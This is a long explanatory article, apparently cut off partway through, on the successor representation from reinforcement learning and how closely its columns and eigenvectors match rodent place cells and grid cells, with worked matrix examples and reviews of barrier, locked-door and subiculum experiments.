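# Successor representations and rodent place and grid cells: how close the resemblance is and what it shows about learned internal models

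## What are place cells, grid cells and the successor representation?

The successor representation (SR) is a table of predictions about where a learner will go, with one row and one column for each situation the learner can be in. Each entry is the expected number of visits to one situation after starting from another, with later visits counting for less. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993 as a tool for machine learning. Two decades later, researchers computed the table for an animal wandering about a room and found patterns that resemble the activity of place cells and grid cells, two kinds of neuron in the rodent brain. Many neuroscientists regard these neurons as the physical basis of an animal's map of its surroundings. If the resemblance is more than a coincidence, that map may be a set of predictions.

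### Place cells and firing maps

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the mammalian brain. Rats with damage to it do badly in mazes, which led John O'Keefe and his student Jonathan Dostrovsky, in London, to record from single hippocampal neurons in freely moving rats. They used 23 animals, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Their short preliminary report, *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (1971), described neurons that became active when the rat was in one particular part of the testing platform.

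Neuroscientists now call such a neuron a place cell, and the region where it is active its firing field. A place cell typically produces less than one spike (the brief electrical pulse by which neurons signal) per second outside its field, while some cells produce more than a hundred per second inside it. In a small box, most place cells have one field or a few, and cells next to each other in the brain don't necessarily have fields near each other on the floor.

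Experimenters identify a cell's firing fields from a map of its firing rate, which they calculate from its spike times and a record of the rat's position. Hafting (2005), the paper that announced grid cells, describes a typical method in its *Supplementary Methods*. Rats chase crumbs scattered at random, so that they cover the whole floor, while a camera records the position of a small light on the rat's head 50 times a second. For each spot on the floor, the analyst divides the number of spikes near that spot by the time the rat spent near it, using a bell-shaped weighting about 3 cm wide to define "near". Without this division, any corner where the rat likes to sit would look like a firing field. A field is defined as a connected patch of at least 225 square centimetres where the rate exceeds 20% of the highest rate on the map.

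### Grid cells and modules

The entorhinal cortex lies next to the hippocampus and exchanges signals with it. Researchers had already recorded neurons there with several firing fields each, but in boxes too small to show how the fields were arranged. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, let rats run in a circular enclosure two metres across. They found that each cell's fields sit at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. Each field therefore has six equally distant nearest neighbours, which is why researchers call the pattern a hexagonal lattice.

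To check that they were not imagining the pattern, the team slid a copy of each map across itself and computed the correlation at every shift. A hexagonal lattice produces a central peak with a ring of six peaks around it. Across 45 cells, the average distance from the centre to the ring ranged from 39 to 73 cm, but within any one cell the six distances varied by only about 3 cm, and the angles between them were multiples of 60 degrees. Later researchers turned this kind of test into a single number, the gridness score, which is high for a hexagonal lattice and negative for a square one.

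In a bigger enclosure, the grid cells had more fields at the same density, as though the pattern could extend indefinitely. When Hafting and colleagues rotated a card on the wall by 90 degrees, the lattices of all 24 cells they tested rotated with it. When they switched off the lights, the lattice persisted with its spacing unchanged, though in most cells the fields drifted a little. Landmarks therefore seem to anchor the pattern rather than generate it. Hafting and colleagues suggested that the pattern comes from path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. The evidence for this has grown. According to Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, selectively disrupting grid cells also impairs animals on tasks that depend on path integration.

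Hafting and colleagues found that grid cells recorded at the same spot in the brain had almost identical spacing and orientation, and differed only in where the lattice sat on the floor. Determining whether spacing changes smoothly or in steps across the entorhinal cortex required recording far more cells per animal. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) reviews recordings of nearly 1,000 cells from 15 rats, in which spacing rose in discrete steps in every animal. The cells at each step form a grid module, a group whose lattices are shifted copies of one another. On average, spacing grew by a factor of 1.42 from one module to the next, close to the square root of two, and Moser and colleagues estimate that a rat has fewer than ten modules. The modelling paper *Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs* uses four modules with mean spacings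 of 38.8, 48.4, 65 and 98.4 cm.

Modules can behave independently. When experimenters squashed a familiar square box into a rectangle, the lattices of the smallest module kept their shape, while those of the larger modules shrank with the box. Within a module, the relations between cells are fixed, so two cells whose fields are offset in one room have the same offset in the next. Place cells don't keep their relations in this way. A new room activates a different set of them, and the cells active in both rooms usually fire in unrelated places. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for the discoveries of place cells and grid cells.

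### States, policies and values

The successor representation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect reward. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) lays out the field's basic terms.

A state is a situation the agent can be in. For a rat in a box, a state can be a small patch of floor. In each state the agent takes an action, and its policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing that action. A rat that is equally likely to step in every open direction follows a random walk. The policy and the surroundings together determine the transition matrix T, a table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of being in s′ one step after s. This entry is zero if a wall blocks the step from s to s′, or if the rat could take that step but by habit never does.

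Each state also has a reward R(s), a number that is positive where there is food and zero on bare floor. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, but with delayed rewards scaled down by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

V(s) = the expected total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + ..., starting from s₀ = s

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 if the agent is already there, 9 if it is one step away, 8.1 at two steps and about 3.5 at ten. An agent with good value estimates can act well with little computation by moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value.

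Values combine knowledge of where the agent will go with knowledge of what it will find there. If the food moves, every stored value is out of date even though the building has not changed. An agent could instead store T and R and recalculate values when needed, which copes with the change but means working through long chains of possible steps at every decision. Dayan proposed storing the predictions of where the agent will go separately, already added up over future steps.

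### The table M

The entry M(s, s′) of the successor representation is the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s and follows its policy, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ. The formula follows from one fact about transition matrices. If T holds the probabilities for one step, then T multiplied by itself holds the probabilities for two steps, T³ those for three, and so on. To count discounted visits, add all of these up with their weights:

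M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + ... = (I − γT)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it counts the visit the agent is making at the start. The second equality is the matrix version of the school formula for a geometric series. Multiply the long sum by (I − γT), and every term cancels except I. (Carvalho and colleagues begin counting one step later, so their M is T(I − γT)⁻¹. The definition here includes the present visit.)

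Value is now a simple product. The reward an agent can expect from s is the number of discounted visits it will make to each state, times the reward waiting in that state, summed over all states:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), or in matrix form V = MR

Take three states in a line, A→B→C, where the agent always moves forward and the run ends at C. The one-step table T has a 1 from A to B, a 1 from B to C, and nothing in the row for C. Two steps lead only from A to C, and three steps lead nowhere, so the series stops after three terms. With γ = 0.9 the sum is:

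| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is a reward of 10 at C and nothing elsewhere, A is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the reward then moves to B, the row for A is still (1, 0.9, 0.81), so the agent can work out that A is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 without walking the route again. An agent that had stored only the number 8.1 would have to relearn A's value.

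The table does depend on how the agent behaves. If the agent stays put half the time when it is at A, the row for A becomes roughly (1.82, 0.82, 0.74), and a reward of 10 at C now makes A worth about 7.4, even though the layout hasn't changed. M therefore describes both the layout and how the agent tends to move through it. Most of what is distinctive about the SR as a theory of neurons comes from this dependence on behaviour.

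Dayan also intended the SR to help a learner generalise between states with similar successors, as Gershman, Moore and colleagues explain in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*. Two doors into the same corridor have nearly the same row in M, so what the agent learns about the value of one carries over to the other, however different the doors look.

### Learning M one step at a time

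An agent does not need to know T to arrive at M. It can start with a guess and correct it after every step, by a method called temporal-difference learning. After moving from s to s′, the agent adjusts each entry j in the row for s:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η [ 1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j) ]

The term 1(s = j) is 1 if j is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. The expression in brackets is the new estimate (the visit just made plus the discounted row of the next state) minus the old one.

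The three-state agent starts with M equal to the identity matrix, so no row contains any future visits, and η = 0.1. The agent then steps from A to B. Its row for A is (1, 0, 0) and its row for B is (0, 1, 0), so the new estimate for A is (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0.9, 0). This differs from the old row by (0, 0.9, 0). The agent adds a tenth of that error to the old row, which becomes (1, 0.09, 0).

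The entry for C in A's row is still zero, because the agent had not been beyond B when it made the update. The agent then steps from B to C, and the same arithmetic changes B's row to (0, 1, 0.09). On the next run, the update for the step from A to B uses B's new row, so A's row becomes (1, 0.171, 0.0081) and now includes a prediction of C. After 50 runs, the entry for B in A's row is 0.895, close to its true value of 0.9, while the entry for C approaches its true value more slowly.

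The rule is local and requires little computation, which makes it an attractive hypothesis about what brains do, but it is still mostly a guess. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have often assumed people learn an SR this way but have largely not tested the assumption against alternatives.

### Eigenvectors

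Grid cells are compared with a different property of M, its eigenvectors. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, one for each state, usually changes the numbers' relative sizes. If every number is instead multiplied by the same factor, the list is an eigenvector of the matrix and the factor is its eigenvalue.

The one-way chain is no good as an illustration, since its M has only one eigenvector (up to scale). Let the agent wander back and forth instead, in a corridor with three positions: left, middle and right. From the middle it goes left or right with equal probability. At either end it steps back to the middle half the time and bumps into the wall, staying put, the other half. With γ = 0.9, M is:

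| Starting from | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.36 | 3.10 | 2.54 |
| Middle | 3.10 | 3.79 | 3.10 |
| Right | 2.54 | 3.10 | 4.36 |

Multiplying the matrix by the pattern (1, 0, −1), which is high on the left and low on the right, gives 4.36 − 2.54 = 1.82 for the first row, 3.10 − 3.10 = 0 for the second and −1.82 for the third. The result is the original pattern times 1.82, so (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.82. The other two eigenvectors are the flat pattern (1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 10, and the pattern (1, −2, 1), which is high at both ends and low in the middle, with eigenvalue 0.69.

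Even in this small example, the eigenvectors look like waves, with one flat, one slow and one fast. Smoother waves have larger eigenvalues. Every column of M is a weighted sum of the three waves. The middle column, (3.10, 3.79, 3.10), is a bump made from a large amount of the flat wave and a small amount of the fastest one. A long corridor has longer waves and more of them, and on a two-dimensional floor the waves become patterns that repeat across the room.

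### The two claims

In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2014), Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that the hippocampus encodes the successor matrix, M. They suggested that each place cell represents one state and fires in proportion to the expected discounted number of future visits to that state from the animal's current location. As *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* describes, the activity of all the cells when the rat is at one spot corresponds to a row of M, and a single cell's firing map across the whole floor corresponds to a column.

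The first claim is that columns of M resemble place fields. In the three-position corridor, the cell for the middle has the map (3.10, 3.79, 3.10), strongest at its own position and weaker to either side. In the one-way chain, the cell for C has the map (0.81, 0.9, 1), so it is already active at A and fires more as the animal gets closer to C. The traditional view is that a place cell marks where the animal is, but on this view it also reflects where the animal is about to go. The two views predict different firing wherever walls or habits make some future positions more likely than others.

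The second claim is that eigenvectors of M "strikingly resemble grid cells", as Stachenfeld and colleagues put it. They suggested that these eigenvectors might give a brain a compressed version of M, in which the slowest-varying patterns change sign at doorways and so divide a building into rooms. In 2017 they developed both claims with simulations of a range of published experiments.

The claim about grid cells is riskier than the claim about place cells because the pattern to be matched is far more specific. Many models that have nothing to do with prediction can produce a bump of activity that fades with distance. It is much harder to match a hexagonal lattice that recurs in shifted copies at a handful of fixed spacings.

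## Do columns of the successor representation behave like place cells?

Many theories predict a plain bump of activity, so researchers testing the successor representation on place cells have to look where it predicts something else: on tracks that a rat always runs in the same direction, near walls, and around goals where the rat lingers. More recently, they have also locked doors between rooms to see whether changing only the available routes changes place fields.

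### Rows, columns and a long track

A simulated place field is a column of M, because each cell has a fixed s′ and its activity is M(s, s′) as the rat's position s varies. A row gives the activity of all the cells at one position. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* points out that the column for a state also shows which other states are likely to lead to it.

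If a rat wanders without any preference, it is as likely to get from s to s′ as from s′ to s, so M is symmetric and its rows look like its columns. Once the rat has habits, the rows and columns differ.

Take a long track with γ = 0.9, and consider one cell whose preferred place is far from either end. Let f(d) be its activity when the rat is d steps away. From there, the expected number of discounted visits to the preferred place is 0.9 times the expected number from wherever the rat steps next. If it steps left or right with equal probability, then

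f(d) = 0.9 × [½ f(d − 1) + ½ f(d + 1)]

Suppose the activity shrinks by the same factor r with each step away. Substituting this into the equation gives r = 0.45 + 0.45r², whose solution between 0 and 1 is r = 0.63. The field falls off at this rate on both sides.

If the rat steps right 90% of the time, the two sides need separate equations. To the left of the preferred place, the next step brings the rat closer with probability 0.9, so r = 0.81 + 0.09r² and r = 0.88. Once the rat has passed the place, a step brings it closer with probability of only 0.1, so r = 0.09 + 0.81r² and r = 0.10. As a fraction of the cell's peak, the activity is:

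| Policy | 4 steps before | 2 before | 1 before | Preferred place | 1 beyond | 2 beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of left and right | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 90% right | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If the field includes every position where activity exceeds 20% of the peak, the unbiased walk produces a symmetric field seven positions long. The biased walk produces a field of 13 positions, none of them beyond the preferred place.

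The row for a rat at one spot is the mirror image of this. Cells for places up to a dozen steps ahead are active, while cells for places behind are nearly silent. A cell that anticipates a place starts firing before the rat gets there, so its field on a firing map stretches back towards where the rat came from. This is why the population's activity can extend forwards while each cell's field extends backwards.

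### Skewed fields, barriers and goals

In their 2017 simulations, Stachenfeld and colleagues compared the SR with two simpler models of a place cell. In one of them, firing depends on the straight-line distance from the field's centre and falls off along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. In the other, it depends on the length of the shortest path that the animal could walk. Their predictions differ as follows:

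| Model | Track always run one way | Barrier across the floor | Goal where the animal lingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Symmetric field | Field passes through the barrier | No effect |
| Shortest path | Symmetric field | Field bends around the barrier | No effect |
| SR | Field stretches backwards | Field bends around the barrier | More firing at the goal and before it |

Mehta, Quirk and Wilson (2000) trained rats to run repeatedly in one direction along a narrow track and found that place fields, symmetric at first, became skewed against the direction of travel. Stachenfeld and colleagues got the same qualitative pattern from an SR in which 90% of steps went right. Neither distance model can produce this skew, because neither includes the direction in which the animal runs. The skew also developed with experience, as it should if the animal is learning M. This is probably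 the best evidence for the SR among the classic recordings.

The evidence from barriers is less decisive. Alvernhe, Save and Poucet (2011) recorded from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, in a maze with a direct route to the reward and two detours. When they blocked the direct route with a transparent barrier, place fields near the barrier changed shape much more than fields further away. The simulated SR fields did the same, because an animal's route changes most near the blocked path and the discount factor gives changes many steps away little effect. This result counts against the straight-line distance model, but the shortest-path model also predicts that fields will bend around a barrier, as does any theory in which place cells respond to the sight of a nearby wall.

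The successor representation has had mixed success in explaining how place cells respond to goals. Hollup and colleagues (2001) had rats swim around a ring-shaped pool until they reached a hidden platform. The segment of the ring with the platform contained the most place field centres, and the segment just before it consistently contained the second most. Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated the pool as a ring of states, with an animal that never turned back and tended to linger near the platform. The simulated cells fired more around the platform and in the approach to it.

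However, Hollup and colleagues counted fields, and a model with one cell per state can't have more cells at the goal than it has states there. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggested that uncertainty about location could help explain the result. Blurring a skewed field moves its peak backwards, so some peaks near the platform would end up in the preceding segment. That might explain why this segment had the second-most fields, but it does less to explain why the platform's own segment had the most.

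The SR also predicts larger fields near the reward because the rat lingers there, but Hollup and colleagues found fields of roughly the same size everywhere. If a rat stays at the platform half the time, each arrival counts as 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82 discounted visits instead of one. Every entry in the platform's column therefore rises by 82%, and more of the approach lies above any fixed firing threshold. If the threshold is instead a percentage of each cell's own peak, the proportional rise cancels out, so the size of the mismatch depends partly on how one measures a field. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and called the SR an incomplete account of how reward affects place fields.

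They also made clear that a new reward shouldn't change place fields immediately. M depends only on the animal's movements, so the fields should shift gradually as the animal changes its habits and then gains experience of the new ones.

### How neurons could learn M

The temporal-difference rule corrects each row of M by comparing a prediction with what happened next. Neuroscientists have found signals that look like these prediction errors in the striatum, a region involved in learning about reward, but they don't know of a hippocampal circuit that uses them to learn a map. In 2023 three groups published ways around this problem.

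One of them relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a well-established property of many synapses. If one neuron fires within a few tens of milliseconds before another, the connection from the first to the second gets stronger, and if it fires within a similar time after, the connection gets weaker. But a rat can take seconds to run from one place field to the next. George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, address this mismatch with theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus that rises and falls about eight to ten times a second. As a rat crosses a place field, the cell fires progressively earlier in each theta cycle. The active cells therefore fire within each cycle in the order in which the rat passes through their fields, which compresses several seconds of running into about a tenth of a second.

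George and colleagues simulated 50 place cells in CA3, the region that sends input to CA1, around a five-metre loop. As a simulated rat ran about 58 laps in one direction over 30 minutes, the connections from CA3 to CA1 changed according to spike timing. The resulting connection strengths closely matched a successor matrix trained on the same laps by temporal-difference learning, with an R² of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the progressive shift in firing, R² fell to 0.63 and the backward skew disappeared. Learning was also slower, with R² taking 11.5 minutes rather than 2.5 to reach 0.5. In a simulation of two connected rooms, the full model reached an R² of 0.74 after two hours. Some of the simulated connections switch from exciting the next cell to inhibiting it, which George and colleagues acknowledge real connections don't do.

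In *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) also use spike timing and a pathway from CA3 to CA1, and prove that their network is equivalent to an algorithm called TD(λ). At λ = 0, this is the rule from the previous section, which corrects one estimate using the next. At λ = 1, the learner ignores its earlier estimates and averages over the complete routes it has taken.

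In the network, λ depends on how long the animal spends in each state. It is near 0 during ordinary running and near 1 during replay, when place cells fire in rapid sequence along a route while the animal rests or pauses. Bono and colleagues suggest that replay could therefore speed up learning in a new environment, because information about a distant state doesn't have to spread back one step per run.

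The model in *Neural learning rules* is a recurrent network, in which neurons send signals to one another in loops. Its connections store the one-step table T instead of M. When the input for the current state arrives, activity circulates through these connections. Each pass moves the prediction one step further ahead and multiplies it by γ, and the activity settles at the sum of all the passes, which is the row of M for that state. Because γ is the strength with which neurons respond, the network can switch between short-range and long-range predictions without new learning.

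Mehrotra and Dubé (2023) point out in *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* that these mechanisms don't exclude one another. Later work on them includes *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* (2025), which examines how the symmetry of a local learning rule affects a network's predictions and its ability to generalise.

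None of the models shows that a real hippocampus learns M, but together they counter the objection that it couldn't. They also make the skewed fields on tracks harder to interpret. If spike timing and theta are enough to skew a field, a rat's fields would skew whether or not any part of its brain used them to calculate value.

### New barriers

The recurrent network also has an advantage when a path is blocked. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which always walks from A to B to C, has learned M perfectly. A barrier is then placed between B and C, so that every run ends at B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first blocked run lowers M(B, C) from 0.9 to 0.81. It leaves M(A, C) unchanged, because the agent updated its row for A before it met the barrier. The agent needs seven blocked runs to halve the entry for B and 17 to halve the entry for A. During those runs, a cell for C would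 keep firing at A even though the agent can no longer reach C.

Mehrotra and Dubé describe this as a general weakness of the SR: after the connections between states change, it corrects the step that changed but not the steps leading up to it, unless the agent walks them again. A network that stores T avoids this problem because, once the connection from B to C has weakened, its activity settles at the corrected row of M for every starting point.

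Real place cells respond to a new barrier almost immediately. Many develop a second field, so they fire on both sides of the barrier, and with further exploration they either keep both fields or lose one. A state-based SR trained by temporal differences can't respond this quickly, because inserting a barrier doesn't change M until the animal has moved around it.

*Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation* (de Cothi and Barry, 2020) offers a remedy. It replaces the list of states with simulated boundary vector cells, which are neurons that fire when there is a wall at a particular distance and compass direction, for example 10 cm to the north. Each location produces its own pattern of activity across these cells. The model learns a successor matrix whose entries describe how strongly the firing of one boundary cell predicts the later firing of another. These predictions about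 features, rather than states, are called successor features. Each simulated place cell adds up the boundary cells' current activity, weighted by one row of the matrix, and fires if the total is high enough.

A new barrier now affects the place cells at once, because it changes the boundary cells' activity even though the matrix is still the same. In the simulations, 23% of 160 place cells immediately formed a duplicate field on the other side of the barrier. In 19% of those, one of the two fields then faded as the simulated rat explored and the matrix was updated to reflect its new behaviour. The rest kept both fields for the equivalent of 40 minutes of foraging. (The paper gives the counts as 32 of 160 and 7 of 32, which don't match its percentages, whereas 37 duplicating cells would match both.) When de Cothi and Barry removed the barrier, the fields more or less returned to their original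 form.

The model also gives ordinary fields more realistic shapes. In an open box, a state-based SR produces round fields, while those of de Cothi and Barry's cells often stretch along the walls, as real place fields do. When de Cothi and Barry lengthened or compressed the box, the fields lengthened or shrank with it.

Only part of this success is due to the SR. The boundary inputs alone produce the immediate duplication, and an older model that sums boundary cells with fixed weights produces it too. Prediction adds only the slower change, in which some duplicates disappear.

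A 2013 experiment also favours boundary inputs. *Place Field Repetition and Purely Local Remapping in a Multicompartment Environment* describes recordings from rats foraging in four connected compartments. Place cells tended to fire at the same position in each compartment, even after extensive experience. Boundary cells would produce this repetition because the compartments have the same arrangement of walls. A state-based SR would not, since being in one corner doesn't make the rat especially likely to visit the matching corner next door. Activity also clustered around the doorways, and changing one part of the maze altered firing only in that part. Both an SR with a small discount factor and a response to nearby walls would produce such local changes.

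### Locked doors and movable barriers

Inserting a barrier changes the available routes, but it also changes the animal's behaviour and the shape of its surroundings. In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) built a maze in which they could change only the routes. It had four identical boxes, each 60 cm across, arranged in a square and joined by saloon-style doors that rats could push open. Small locks at the top of each door could block it in one or both directions, and a rat couldn't see them unless it reared up. On each trial a bell rang at one of the boxes, and the experimenters scattered food there until the rat had finished foraging.

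Each day had five sessions of 12 trials. All doors were open in the first two sessions. In the next two, the experimenters either locked one door completely or made all four doors one-way, and in the last they unlocked everything again. The rats learned quickly, already pushing less on locked doors in the first quarter of a session, and they kept avoiding those doors after they were unlocked.

The rats' place cells didn't respond to the changes in the doors. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 261 place cells in the sequences with one locked door and 161 in the sequences with one-way doors, from five rats. They compared firing maps only for periods of foraging inside a box, when the rats behaved similarly whether the doors were open or not. Within 25 cm of the doors, maps from before and after the locking were as similar as maps from two sessions with every door open. The size, position and firing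 rate of the fields didn't change in response either. In the locked-door sequences, only 13 cells changed with the state of the door, no more than changed between two identical sessions. Of the 56 cells with a field near the locked door, 3 changed with its state.

The SR predicts that fields will change when a transition becomes impossible, and Duvelle and colleagues note that it reproduces Alvernhe's findings over a similar timescale. The null result is evidence against the SR and even stronger evidence against a network that stores T. Such a network would update its fields quickly once the rat had learned about the door, and these rats had clearly learned about it.

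Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the patterns best explained by the SR might appear when an animal's behaviour is more repetitive, which offers a possible defence of the SR account. M depends on what the animal does, and these rats stayed in a box for at least 30 seconds on each trial. Even with every door open, a foraging rat near a door would seldom go through it in the next second or two. The entries of M linking the two sides were therefore probably already small, and locking the door would have reduced them only slightly. In Alvernhe's maze, by contrast, the barrier blocked the route that the rats normally ran. This defence is reasonable, but if the SR of a foraging rat barely changes when a door is locked, researchers can't use most recordings from foraging rats to distinguish it from a plain map of places.

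Some later results give more support to the idea that connections matter. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) reports recordings from a four-room maze in which doors lock halfway through the experiment. New place fields emerged at a recently locked door after replay there. An average over hundreds of cells could easily hide a few such fields, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Duvelle's. But the paper presents it as support for a different theory, in which replay builds maps by combining reusable elements such as walls and rewards.

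*Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025) reports that an unfamiliar detour strongly changed place-cell firing. But like Alvernhe's barrier, a detour changes an animal's movements as well as the connections between places, so the result doesn't show which change the cells responded to.

The most ambitious barrier experiment is in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers* (Widloski and Foster, 2022). Rats searched for liquid chocolate in a 90 cm square arena with nine wells. Before each session, the experimenters put barriers in six of 12 slots, using a new one of the 924 possible arrangements each time. Some rats went through more than 90 sessions. The barriers were made of thin, widely spaced rods, so they blocked movement but left the view and smell of the arena mostly intact.

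Replay adapted to new layouts. When the rats paused, their place cells fired in sequences that traced routes around the current barriers. Widloski and Foster scored how well the replayed routes fitted the actual layout and each of the other 923 layouts. In 27 of 31 sessions, the actual layout scored higher than 95% of the alternatives. Place fields changed much less. Widloski and Foster compared each cell's firing maps between neighbouring sessions and classified 58% of 2,887 comparisons as stable. When they compared the activity of the whole population at each spot, 87% of comparisons were stable.

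Widloski and Foster conclude that the hippocampus combines a mostly fixed map of places with flexible sequences that run over it. This fits poorly with the SR, which encodes routes in the place fields themselves. However, their test for stability was lenient. They counted a cell as stable if its first map resembled its own second map more than it resembled the second maps of 95% of randomly chosen cells. A field that stayed in place but bent around a barrier, as the SR predicts, could easily pass.

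In the unstable comparisons, fields changed most near barriers that had moved. When a barrier returned to its old position in a third session, the cells tended to fire as they had before. Widloski and Foster interpret these as cells that respond to the presence or absence of nearby barriers. De Cothi and Barry's boundary inputs would produce similar responses, which don't require the cells to predict anything.

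Replay needs some record of which routes are open. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) argues against using the SR for this because it can't be updated efficiently after the layout changes and depends on the animal's policy. The model instead uses a relative of the SR called the default representation, which keeps information about barriers separate from a map of the open space. Its simulated replays went around newly placed barriers, but the modellers supplied the barrier information directly whenever the environment changed, so the simulation doesn't show how a rat would acquire that information within a session.

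### A better match in the subiculum

CA1 sends signals to the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus. Neurons there have a confusing variety of firing patterns, including long fields along walls and fields in several corners of a box. Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2025), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, propose that the subiculum encodes the successor representation. In their model, place cells provide the input, and subicular cells learn to predict future place-cell activity.

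Rats and mice like to run along walls and to sit in corners. If a cell's firing reflects where the animal will be over the next 20 seconds, a place field beside a wall should stretch into a band along it, and a field in one corner should spread to the corners the animal usually visits next. To capture such habits, Bennett and colleagues trained their model on the paths of real animals. They compared it with three existing sets of recordings from the subiculum, made by different methods in square boxes of different sizes:

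| Recordings | Animals | Method | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muessig and colleagues | 3 rats | Electrodes | 62.5 cm |
| Sun and colleagues | 5 mice | Calcium imaging, which detects activity as changes in fluorescence | 30 cm |
| Poulter and colleagues | 6 rats | Electrodes | 100 cm |

They took their CA1 recordings from eight other rats, which ran in the same 62.5 cm box that Muessig and colleagues used.

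The main comparison is between whole populations of real and simulated cells. Bennett and colleagues divided each firing map into nine squares, calculated the correlation between every pair of squares, and averaged the resulting tables across cells. They did the same for the simulated cells and measured how well the real and simulated tables agreed. The recorded data comprised 2,425 maps from the subiculum and 311 from CA1. They also tested two simpler models: an SR trained on random paths with no attraction to walls, and the simulated place cells on their own.

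| Model | Correlation with subiculum | Correlation with CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| SR, real paths | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| SR, random paths | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Place cells alone | 0.79 | 0.82 |

In the subiculum, the SR trained on real paths fitted significantly better than either alternative. In CA1, the region for which Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed the SR, none of the differences was significant, so this test doesn't show whether cells there encode predictions or only the animal's location.

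The model also comes close to the recorded proportions of two cell types. In a one-metre square, about 6% of its simulated cells counted as corner cells, compared with 7% of real cells in the subiculum and none of the simulated place cells. Its share of boundary-responsive cells was within 5.5% of the recorded share, while place cells alone fell short by 17.2% and a population of boundary vector cells overshot by 58.9%. The last comparison is lopsided, because a population made up entirely of boundary cells is bound to contain too many of them.

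The model also reproduces the doubling of fields at a new barrier, but only if some of its place-cell inputs double first. The immediate response therefore still has to be explained by whatever drives the place cells.

Bennett and colleagues then looked for the backward skew that Mehta had found on tracks. They selected cells with a field near a wall and checked whether the field shifted between two sessions against the direction in which the animal had mostly run through it. Fields in 147 cells from the subiculum did shift this way, though the correlation was weak (−0.22). In 105 cells from CA1, the correlation was −0.11, which was not significant. With samples of this size, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Bennett and colleagues suggest that CA1 fields may skew on tracks and not in open boxes because animals behave much less regularly in a box.

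Their estimate of how far ahead each region predicts is more informative. They varied γ to find the value that best fitted each cell. A discount factor of γ gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the simulation ran at about ten steps a second, so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of about one second and γ = 0.995 about 20 seconds. Horizons of 16 to 20 seconds best fitted cells in the subiculum, and horizons of one to two seconds best fitted cells in CA1.

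The length of the prediction horizon may explain the lack of a clear winner in CA1. Bennett and colleagues trained the model for their main comparison with γ = 0.995, which they later estimated to be far too long a horizon for CA1. A shorter horizon might not settle the matter, because at γ = 0.9 a simulated cell looks much like the place cell that drives it. The inputs also matter. Bennett and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which successor features built on boundary cells described CA1 better than those built on place cells. Bennett and colleagues now favour a hierarchy in which CA1 makes short-range predictions from boundary signals and the subiculum makes long-range predictions from CA1.

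If CA1 activity predicts a rat's position only a second or two ahead, foraging is a poor test of this, because the rat could go almost anywhere nearby in that time. The evidence that CA1 fields are predictive is strongest on one-way tracks, where the rat always moves in the same direction.

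## Why do the eigenvectors form repeating patterns?

The eigenvectors of M look like waves because waves that fit the room keep their shape under a random walk. Each random step replaces the value at every spot on the floor with the average of the values next to it. This averaging changes the shape of most patterns, but it only makes these waves shallower. Reward plays no part in this, and several methods unrelated to reward produce the same waves.

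### M has the same eigenvectors as T

Suppose that v is an eigenvector of the one-step matrix T with eigenvalue λ, so that Tv = λv. Multiplying by T again gives T²v = λ²v, then T³v = λ³v, and so on. M is the discounted sum of all these powers, so

Mv = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + γ³λ³ + ...)v = v / (1 − γλ)

The sum is finite because no eigenvalue of a transition matrix is larger than 1 in size, and γ is less than 1. So v is also an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γλ). Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, prove this for any policy.

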